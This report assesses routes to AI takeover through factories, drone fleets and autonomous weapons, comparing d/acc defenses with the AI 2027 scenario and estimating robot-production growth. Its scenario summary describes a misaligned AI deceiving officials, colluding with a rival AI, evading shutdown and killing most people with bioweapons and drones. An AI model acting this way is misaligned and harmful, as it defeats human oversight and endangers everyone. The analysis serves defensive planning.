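# Robot Factories, State Drone Fleets and Autonomous Weapons as Routes to AI Takeover: Judging Which Safeguards Would Work

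## What the civilian defense agenda covers and which takeover routes it leaves out

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems control what happens to a country or the whole world, and people can no longer take that power back. The main worry is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A takeover route is a sequence of steps by which such a system could gain this power. On some routes, the AI attacks directly, by breaking into computers or releasing a disease. On others, it gains power through drones, robots and factories that governments pay for and place under AI management because they want the results.

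The usual argument that an AI would seek power does not assume malice. As *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) explains, an AI with any of a very wide range of goals would do better with more resources and no threats to its safety, and people both occupy the resources and pose a threat. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, calls this hypothesis speculative and is suspicious of complex stories with many steps, but he takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 8 or 9%.

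Vitalik Buterin's d/acc is the best-known civilian agenda for defending against an AI takeover. The name is short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

### Four kinds of defense

The proposal is to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and to choose those that don't give a central authority more power. Buterin's favorite example is Switzerland, which is hard to invade because of its mountains. He credits them, along with good political strategy, for the country's ability to leave so much power with its cantons and voters. On the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy, power was more centralized. New technology could make other places similarly hard to attack, and so help them keep power decentralized.

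The decentralized half of the idea comes from distrust of powerful protectors. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants to build tools that keep people safe even if neither the people nor the AIs in charge turn out to be good. He objects to plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that they will use it wisely, because the danger often starts with those who hold central power.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four categories, first separating the physical world from the digital one. Large-scale physical defense includes conventional military systems, such as the Iron Dome missile shield. He thinks sturdy infrastructure is the more underrated part. Examples are Starlink's satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion, and equipment that lets a community live without long supply chains. He expects supply failures to cause most of the deaths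 in a nuclear war. Biological defense works at the small scale and includes air filters, far-UVC lamps that disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light, sewage monitoring that catches outbreaks early, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from open instructions.

In the world of bits, he separates cyber defense from information defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers the cases where they can. His examples include the separate security chip inside a phone, which stays protected even if someone hacks the rest of the device, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove citizenship of a country without revealing which citizen they are. Information defense covers the cases where people cannot easily agree. The standard example is Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, whose algorithm favors notes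 that users across the political spectrum approve over notes that are merely popular.

*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) uses a newer label, "sanctuary technology", for systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Why Vitalik Says Ethereum Must Build Sanctuary Tech Now* (2026), the examples Buterin gave in March 2026 were Starlink, AI models that people run on their own machines, the messaging app Signal, and Community Notes. None of the four limits what a government's own drones can do.

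In January 2025 Buterin listed three ways an AI might take over the world and matched each with a defense. He proposed cyber defense against an AI that hacks our computers, biological defense against one that creates a super-plague, and information defense against one that persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another. He left out physical force, although large-scale physical defense is the first of his own four categories.

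### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of a takeover that includes physical force. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has one ending in which the United States slows down and another, relevant here, in which it races China.

AI 2027 is a scenario that its authors call both their best guess and one of many possible futures. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and gives no probability for the sequence as a whole. Its authors say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and they compare guessing the strategy of an AI smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In November 2025 they clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence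 when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Readers can use the scenario to see how the steps might connect without accepting any of its dates.

In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain has a misaligned model, Agent-3, which mostly does what people tell it to do but shades the truth and prefers whatever looks good to its overseers. Its successor, Agent-4, is "adversarially misaligned", meaning it deliberately works to subvert the company. Researchers notice warning signs, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. It then designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. By December 2027, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and within a few months it becomes a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. Agent-5 could already attempt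 an open coup in December, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions.

The arming starts in 2028, when Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that could resist all of these within a few months. Senior officers are uneasy about letting machines act without a person approving the decision, but they accept it and speed up the AI's deployment across the forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AI makes the same argument to its own government. By then the two systems have privately agreed to support each other's interests against the humans, so neither government can rely on its own AI to correct these claims.

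Both countries then create special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules and the AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers who lost their jobs elsewhere move in for high pay, and Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. That pace depends on contested estimates of how quickly automated factories can multiply.

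In 2029 the two sides, now heavily armed, make peace. At the AIs' suggestion, each country agrees to replace its system with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the United States swap out the chips that run Agent-5. The swap is real, but the deal is a sham because the two misaligned AIs have built Consensus-1 around a compromise between their own goals. More zones open around the world. Everyone understands that the machines could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes quietly.

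Consensus-1 attacks only after factories and solar panels have spread across prairies and icecaps with official permission. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill most of the survivors.

### The steps and the defenses side by side

The table lists the steps from *AI 2027*, who ordered or allowed each one, and which of Buterin's four categories could make a difference. The judgments in the last column are inferences from how each defense works.

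| Step in the race ending | Who orders or permits it | Which defenses apply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 starts advising senior officials (December 2027 to early 2028) | OpenBrain, the oversight committee, the officials themselves | Information defense, if officials also consult an independent AI |
| Each military hears that its rival is arming (2028) | Commanders accept the advice | Information defense, weakly, since the evidence is secret |
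| Humans leave the loop and the AI enters the forces (2028) | Military leadership | None directly; cyber defense stops intruders, and this AI has an invitation |
| Special economic zones fill with factories (2028) | Both governments, with private investors | None |
| Output reaches a million robots a month (end of 2028) | The same governments and investors | None |
| Consensus-1 replaces both AIs (2029) | Both governments, under international monitoring | Cyber defense can confirm which model runs on the chips, but cannot confirm its goals |
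| Zones spread into areas where people live (2029–2030) | Governments grant permission | Information defense, weakly |
| Biological attack, then drones (mid-2030) | No human | Biological defense strongly; large-scale physical defense against the drones |

Only the last row describes something any government would recognize as an attack. Everything in the rows above it is lawful, because governments have waived their own rules for the zones. It is also well funded, and the armed forces and politicians who receive the machines have asked for them. A defense designed to repel an intruder therefore has nothing to respond to until the last row.

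The agenda is strong against a plague. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that rapid testing and having infected people stay home could cut it threefold, and that even crude strengthening of the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he rounds to perhaps 10 to 20 and considers enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic sequences would make it hard to release a pathogen secretly. Buterin claims that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from trying, though he does not promise that the defenses would succeed.

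The scenario exposes a weak point in that deterrence argument. By 2030 Consensus-1 controls many millions of robots and has no rival. If filters and sensors made a plague unreliable, it could use the robots instead, or it could wait. In the story it waits unusually long, because each month of consolidation improves its odds. Good biological defenses would therefore make the outcome depend more on who commands the drones and robots. That is still a gain, since the fleet might have weaknesses that a pathogen lacks, but filters and sensors would not stop the fleet.

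Information defense applies at an earlier stage than the other categories, so its limits matter more. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their plot does not need an AI with uncanny powers of persuasion and would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. A well-advised official can test an ordinary lobbyist's case, and Buterin argues that politicians and civil servants are the people who most need good defensive AI, since a few decision makers could adopt it much faster than a whole population. But the claim in this plot is about a rival's secret weapons. The evidence for it is in classified files that no public fact-checking system can reach, and an official who asks a second AI learns little if that AI has a stake in the same answer. The false claim also becomes true once both countries have acted on the warning, because each can then observe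 real factories and drones on the other side.

AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, which is before the first zone opens. On its assumptions, which include an AI far beyond the best human experts in every field, a safeguard on the robots themselves would arrive too late. If the AI were less capable or had won over fewer officials, people could still refuse a purchase, inspect a factory or cut off a supply during the buildup of 2028 and 2029.

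### What Buterin says about militaries

Buterin does consider armies. In the 2023 essay he described the human in the loop as a check on dictators. People in that position, he wrote, have prevented nuclear wars, allowed the Berlin Wall to open and saved lives during the Holocaust, and "if armies are robots, this check disappears completely." He imagined a ruler who gets drunk at ten in the evening, takes offense at something on social media at eleven, and sends a robotic invasion force across the border before midnight. He was also uneasy about enthusiasm for military technology in general, because it seemed to assume that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side. When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested in 2024 that inserting AI into every part of the military could lead in a bad direction, Buterin replied that it was already doing so.

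In January 2025 he wrote more specifically that the actors most likely to bring about a superintelligence disaster are "realistically militaries", and that any safety law a government passes will by default exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. One of his own proposals was to make the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over, which would push them to secure it. He conceded that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and other actors above the law. That problem clearly applies to a state fleet, meaning the armed or unarmed drones and robots that a government buys and operates, because the owner is the state.

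He also proposed a way to pause industrial AI hardware worldwide. Each machine would carry a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, sign a permission every week. Each permission would cover every device, so nobody could authorize a favored user's machines while stopping the rest. He preferred this to shutdown by legal order, which he thought would invite exemptions "for militaries etc". In July 2025 he called military-adjacent actors the primary source of risk, predicted that they would push hard for exemption from any treaty on advanced hardware, and wrote that "this must not be allowed".

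He also mentions drones briefly in the same reply. One condition for his defenses to work is that local authorities, not all under the control of one AI, run the world's physical security, "incl bio and anti-drone". It is unclear whether cities or small states could do that against a national fleet. He grants that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones, but says it is intuitively clearer how to defend against those. He also warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them to attack, much as happens to both armies in the race ending.

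The agenda's treaties and hardware limits act before a dangerous AI exists, and its filters, sensors and local defenses act when one strikes. It offers much less for the years between, when a government signs a contract for autonomous drones, accepts the supplier's software and connects the fleet to a command system. A government that never exempted its military from the hardware treaty might not reach those years with a dangerous AI in its service, but Buterin's own prediction about how hard militaries will push makes it unwise to count on that.

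### Industrial capacity and existing forces

*AI 2027* combines two takeover routes. Agent-5 directs the factories that make the robots, and it also enters the existing armed forces. A planner who wants to stop it needs to consider the two routes separately, because they depend on different things.

In the industrial route, an AI gains power by directing the construction of factories that make robots and weapons, and then more factories. This capacity does not yet exist, so the AI would need land, electricity, imported parts, specialized machines and many months of construction visible to satellites and customs officers. Owners and governments would also have to keep approving the work for as long as people could still enforce a refusal. The obvious ways to intervene are to restrict the supplies and withhold the permits.

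The command route changes who controls machines that are already in service. An AI might gain control through a software update, through control of the network that carries orders, through authority that commanders delegate to it, or by shaping the advice they act on. The result is a captured system, which an institution built or bought legitimately but which an AI or a small group of people controls against the institution's will. Satellite photographs would not reveal the capture, because the machines would look the same. The definition includes small groups because Buterin's worry about robot armies concerns human rulers as much as machines, and many of the same safeguards apply to both.

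An AI would gain a large force sooner by taking command of a state's drone fleet than by taking over a drone factory. In a hypothetical state with 100,000 drones, a factory adds 5,000 a month and 2% of the fleet is lost each month. An AI that takes command of the fleet has all 100,000 on the first day. An AI that controls only the factory and starts with no drones needs about 26 months to reach that number at the same rates of production and loss.

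## Estimating how fast automated factories could multiply robots and weapons

The drone factory in the hypothetical state makes a steady 5,000 drones a month, and the force loses 2% of its drones each month, so building a force of 100,000 takes about 26 months. If the factory's output doubled every year, it would take about 15 months. Output could grow this fast once machines do all the work in the drone plant and in the plants that supply its motors, tools and building materials. The owners could then use part of the output to build a second plant without having to find workers for it, and the two plants together could build more. Estimates of this process usually give a doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines, or an economy's output, takes to double.

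The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that factories can already double their own equipment in a few weeks to a few months, but that extra equipment is useless without extra workers, whose number grows slowly. A machine that could replace almost all factory workers would remove that limit, and Hanson thought the economy might then double every month or so.

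Later estimates are slower. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the process an industrial explosion and give their estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note published by the research organization Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They have less confidence than usual in the note's methods. They expect AI to take over office and research work before physical work, partly because written records are plentiful and data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. They also expect physical growth to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends but would need years to build millions of robots.

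### From directed workers to factories without people

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages, which they call AI-directed human labor, fully autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

AI-directed labor needs no advanced robots. Workers wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, and an AI watches what they do and tells them how to do it better. With data from thousands of workers, the AI can also redesign the work of a whole factory and coordinate large projects as they happen. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three guesses: workers become about twice as productive, better organization makes firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI now does. The product is 12, which the paper rounds down to 10.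 In a summary of the paper, the authors add that the increase could happen within a few years.

A tenfold rise looks too high for a whole economy on that schedule. Better-directed workers still need machines, steel and electricity, and in the most detailed model of the transition, discussed below, energy production could not double within two years even after full automation. But a government that wants drones can divert steel, motors and electricity from the rest of the economy, so a tenfold rise in drone output within a few years is more plausible.

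The special economic zones in *AI 2027* also start with people building factories on an AI's instructions. Slow progress in robotics therefore gives less protection than it seems to. The workers might act as a check, because they can see at least some of what they are making and can refuse to continue. However, someone following instructions through an earpiece may know little about the finished product.

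In the autonomous stage, machines do the manual work too. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a large set of factories that together can reproduce everything in the set, with machines making parts for other machines. A single robot probably could not copy itself. Many of the robots might be humanoid at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but more specialized designs would follow.

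Growth would also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. One estimate, based on cost data from other industries, is that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the stock reaches 8 times its original size after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter. Without learning, the stock would keep doubling once a year and would be only about 38 times its original size by then.

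Nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build many kinds of structures, is the most speculative stage. Its estimated speed limit is based on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. By the time this stage arrived, whoever controlled the earlier factories would probably have settled the question of control.

### Two rough sums

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the autonomous stage would begin, assuming today's machines and plentiful AI labor to run them. The one they trust more starts from the value of a factory's buildings and equipment and divides it by the value the factory adds each year. A plant worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new equipment a year could in principle reproduce itself in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, the sum is

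$5.4 trillion of capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year ≈ 2.1 years.

The note's summary table prints both methods' ratios upside down, and its text gives the manufacturing figures in billions of dollars when they must be in trillions. Bureau of Economic Analysis data republished in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* show that hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022, more than a hundred times the note's $5.4 billion for all of manufacturing. The unit error doesn't change the result, because the units cancel in the division.

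The paper then adjusts its two-year estimate to between six months and a year. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the two-year figure leaves out human labor, which is roughly half the cost of producing the equipment. The paper predicts that round-the-clock operation will outweigh the labor cost, and estimates that superhuman AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. Nearly all of the reduction comes from this last factor, which is a judgment about a kind of management nobody has yet used.

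The other method works out how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours, and the authors assume it is also twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, then

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

This leaves out the cost of new factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the building cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every two years, each new factory has to pay for itself in two years, so the charge is five times as high. Even if the whole $100,000 price were factory cost, it would rise to $500,000, and a robot would earn about $480,000 in two years. Doubling in two years is therefore feasible, while doubling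 in five months would require factories to be built in weeks. With cheaper AI labor designing and managing robot production, the paper's estimate of the doubling time is again about a year or less.

The appendix ends by putting the first doubling times "on the order of a few years", although both of its calculations gave a year or less. Past experience supports the longer figure. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Based on this work, a planner could reasonably assume a first doubling time of one to three years.

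### Binder's input-output estimate

The factory ratio counts only the manufacturers' own capital, but more robots would also require more mines, power stations, railways and buildings. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) aims to include all of them. Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

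Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, his fuller account, uses 398 of these industries because a few categories do not match up as both an industry and a product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

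To find the fastest growth these tables allow, Binder follows the mathematician John von Neumann and solves an equation of the form

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the list of each industry's yearly output. A holds the materials and services that each industry uses up, D holds the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K holds the equipment and buildings each industry needs for a given output. The solution is the highest growth rate g at which every industry can expand together with nothing left over for consumption.

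For example, a hypothetical industry produces 100 units a year, uses 50 as materials and 5 to replace worn-out machines, and has 45 left for expansion. If it needs 75 units of plant to produce 100 a year, it can grow at 45/75, or 60% a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles in about 14 months.

Binder's result for the American economy is close to that. Including the cost of robots and computing, and with plants keeping today's hours, output grows 56% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 15 months. If plants run at an emergency pace, it doubles in 10 or 11 months. Construction delays and costlier mining lengthen the emergency doubling time to 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, as they surely would, it rises to about 2.2 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates.

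Robots and chips are a small share of the total, and Binder claims in his article that a tenfold rise in their cost would not affect growth significantly. In his longer analysis, however, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years at today's plant hours.

All these figures describe an economy that has already reorganized around growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the changeover industry by industry while holding living standards constant. Machinery and metal production double within months, because the economy starts with so little of them. Energy is the slowest essential industry to double, taking 2.4 years at the emergency pace and about four with realistic construction times. Its next doubling takes roughly half as long. In the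 model, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four. Robot production grows considerably faster in *AI 2027*, reaching a million a month within about a year of the first special economic zones, but that scenario assumes an AI that also invents better technology.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that the doubling time would fall to between four and eight months if owners redesigned production for machines. They could drop offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that need more labor and less capital, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Binder describes these changes as a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainty, so the estimate deserves less weight than the yearly figure.

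Binder says a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is correct, since the robot would have to work 1,000 hours, or just under 42 days. The $30,000 price is a forecast, though. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000, but Binder's longer analysis puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, the payback takes about nine months. The calculation also leaves out repair time and relies on existing factories, so it does not show that the number of robots could double in six weeks.

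Binder also writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. That is true when two countries of equal size both double every year. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, the lead is a factor of about 1.9. Measured by energy production, the lead is even smaller during the changeover, because energy production would not yet have doubled. A lead in weapons could appear much sooner, because weapons depend more on the metal and machinery industries that expand first.

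### Which objections would delay growth and which would stop it

Construction time slows growth but doesn't stop it, and it slows growth more when everything else is faster. In the simple model in Part 3, if a plant could reproduce its own value in a year and started work as soon as it was paid for, the stock of plants would double in about eight months. If each new plant takes six months to start producing, doubling takes about a year, and if it takes two years, doubling takes about 20 months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder's fastest cases assume that AI removes regulatory delay completely, so slow permitting would hold back growth in those cases more than his headline figure suggests.

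Energy is a more serious limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would severely damage the climate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* he calculates that today's solar farms, together with everything needed to build them, take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to make them. An economy that ran on them would keep growing, but it would double in about 17 months, compared with seven on the present energy mix under the same assumptions. Much lighter panels might make up for the energy used to produce them within days, but they depend on materials that nobody yet produces at scale.

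Computer chip production may be harder to scale up. A reader of Part 1 argued that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because making them is complex and has long lead times. Binder was skeptical, but said his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. In Part 4 he grants that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does.

Robots' hands are another weak point. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that humanoids will soon acquire human dexterity, which depends heavily on touch. Binder answers that hardware has been good enough for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook. In those examples, though, a human brain controls the device. Binder's claim that AI could take its place follows from his definition of AGI as able to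 do every remote job, which should include operating a machine remotely. His answer will not persuade someone who doubts that such an AI is close. Poor dexterity would delay factories without people, but it would do little to stop a drone program, because people can assemble the drones and drones don't need hands to fly.

The strongest objection from economists is that tasks that resist automation would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a chain of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest task limits total output. They fit their model to past American growth and find that automation raises output only 4% above its previous trend by 2040, and only 19% by 2060. If a small set of tasks always needs people, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very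 preliminary, and they estimated past automation by querying ChatGPT.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the last one. This works only if those people can learn the remaining task, and training twenty times as many chip engineers, for example, would not be quick. The main disagreement is about how suddenly AI would take over the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues roughly as it has in the past, while Binder starts from a world in which it is complete. In Part 1 he accepts that slow-growth forecasts amount to a prediction that full automation will not happen, and that this prediction may be right.

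The economists' result is less reassuring for a drone fleet than for national income, because many of the tasks that resist automation, such as childcare, are not needed to make drones. But a task that is needed, such as testing flight controllers, would limit production if only people could do it. A government could deliberately create such a limit by requiring a person to carry out one step for every machine.

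Regulation could in principle stop growth, but one country acting alone would mostly move it elsewhere. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, neighboring states would collect the profits, and that if a country refused them, a rival would build a much larger industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. To stop growth, a ban would have to cover every country able to build such an industry. Binder argues from incentives but does not estimate how likely such a ban is. The introduction to a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, makes a similar criticism of his work as a whole, that he shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its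 likelihood."

### How far a fleet grows while a safeguard is on its way

A safeguard is a measure that lets people prevent, stop or survive the misuse of a fleet. Its designers have to allow for how much production will grow before the safeguard is in place. The table gives the factor by which production grows in that time, calculated as 2^(years ÷ doubling time).

| Years until the safeguard works | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
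|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

The growth rate in the two-year column doesn't require AGI, since solar panels and electric cars have already grown that fast with human workers. The yearly column is a sensible planning assumption for weapons once AI directs the work. Binder's four-year figure for energy is a poor guide to weapons production, because a drone program uses a small share of a country's electricity and could expand several times over while national power production barely changed. Orders for machine tools and motors would give an earlier warning than power production.

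A fleet grows more slowly than production at first, because it includes machines from earlier years. In the hypothetical state, which starts with 100,000 drones, constant production brings the fleet to about 178,000 after three years, and it can never exceed 250,000. If production doubles every year, the fleet reaches about 275,000 after two years and 520,000 after three. If the government then ordered enough interceptors for the original fleet and they took three years to arrive, it would have about a fifth of what it needed. Interceptor supply could keep up by also doubling every year, but only if the AI in question did not run the interceptor factories too.

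Safeguards that the manufacturer builds into each new drone work better when fleets grow fast, because new machines soon outnumber old ones. If production doubles yearly and the state starts fitting a shutdown device to every new drone at the end of year two, about 59% of the fleet has one by the end of year three and about 83% by the end of year four. The remaining 17% is about 170,000 drones, more than the state owned at the start. The state would have to modify or scrap those, and people would have to keep control of the production line throughout.

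## Taking stock of the robot fleets, drone factories and autonomous weapons in service

Any estimate of how fast a fleet could grow depends on its current size, which governments seldom disclose. They announce production targets, factory capacity and orders much more readily than the number of drones ready to fly, and news reports often treat these figures as interchangeable.

### Drone production in Ukraine, Russia and China

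Ukraine claims the highest drone output. Independent analysts think it built about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and will build 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. But Deputy Defense Minister Serhiy Boev announced a plan to build more than 7 million in 2026, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed on July 15 that Ukraine already makes 10 million a year and will reach 20 million.

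Part of the gap may come from confusing output with capacity. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the same figure of 10 million as the factories' capacity. Another deputy defense minister, Mstislav Banik, told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could build 20 million a year if its allies provided enough money, which suggests that funding limits production.

In an interview covered in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, forecast a still higher figure of 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026. These are small craft that a pilot flies by watching their video through goggles. The article adds that factories make even more bomber and interceptor drones. If so, the total would exceed 16 million, far more than the president claims. The analysts' 5 to 6 million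 is the safer basis for planning.

TechRadar reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Because the estimate comes from a wartime enemy, it deserves little more trust than a government's claim about itself. Estimates of Chinese output are usually around 2 million a year, but the vast majority are cheap civilian models for beginners. We can learn almost nothing from that figure about the Chinese military's own drones. It is more useful as a sign of how many motors, batteries and trained workers China could turn to military production.

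None of these numbers is the size of a fleet. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target, so the stock depends on how long drones wait between the factory and their last flight. If Ukraine builds 5.5 million a year, it has about 900,000 in stock when each waits two months and about 210,000 when each waits two weeks. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov claims that drones hit more than 800,000 verified Russian targets in 2026. Outsiders can hardly check that, but it gives some idea of how fast a war uses up drones.

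### The Pentagon's drone programs

The United States buys far fewer drones than Ukraine builds. Its main effort to buy small ones is the Drone Dominance Program, which holds competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly competing companies' drones, and the Pentagon then orders from the best performers. It ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet in early 2026 and planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The goal is more than 200,000 by 2027, so the two remaining rounds would have to supply at least 110,000.

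Deliveries have been slower than the orders suggest. By June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones, with thousands in preparation, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. Officials eventually want to pay about $3,000 per drone, down from $5,000, and to buy as many as 150,000 in a single phase. The Pentagon ordered 1,320 FPV drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones under the program, and on July 1 Ukraine issued its first export license for finished combat drones, bound for the US Army.

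Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference on October 14 that the department would handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones "this year and into the millions in years to come". The orders placed and planned by then came to about 90,000, though he may have meant the fiscal year that had begun two weeks earlier. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) also mentions an Army announcement of 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. That budget would be enough only if nearly every drone cost $3,000, the price the program hopes to reach later.

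The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is responsible for larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, according to Senator Roger Wicker, quoted in Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*. The LUCAS, an American drone of this larger type, is a copy of Iran's Shahed and was first used in combat in March 2026, against Iran. The group also absorbed Replicator, a 2023 program to field thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

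Less than a third of that request, $16.9 billion, would buy drones and other uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defenses against drones, $13.5 billion to moving supplies under attack, $4.5 billion to "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion to staff and institutions. The group could take up to five years to spend the money. Hegseth also wants about $50 billion for autonomous systems through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. As of mid-October, Congress had not approved that money, and the House had backed only $60 billion in reconciliation money for all of defense, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*.

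The plan that matters most for a takeover would centralize control of drones without adding any. On September 30 Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters with its own powers to buy and deploy drones. The team setting it up, Project Agincourt, aims for a first working version by October 1, 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Although a new command of this kind needs a law from Congress, the project's leaders wrote in a November 30 memo that without one the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." A single headquarters would make it easier to impose common standards and safeguards, but it would also give an AI that its commanders trusted easier access to every service's drones.

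### Factory robots and humanoids

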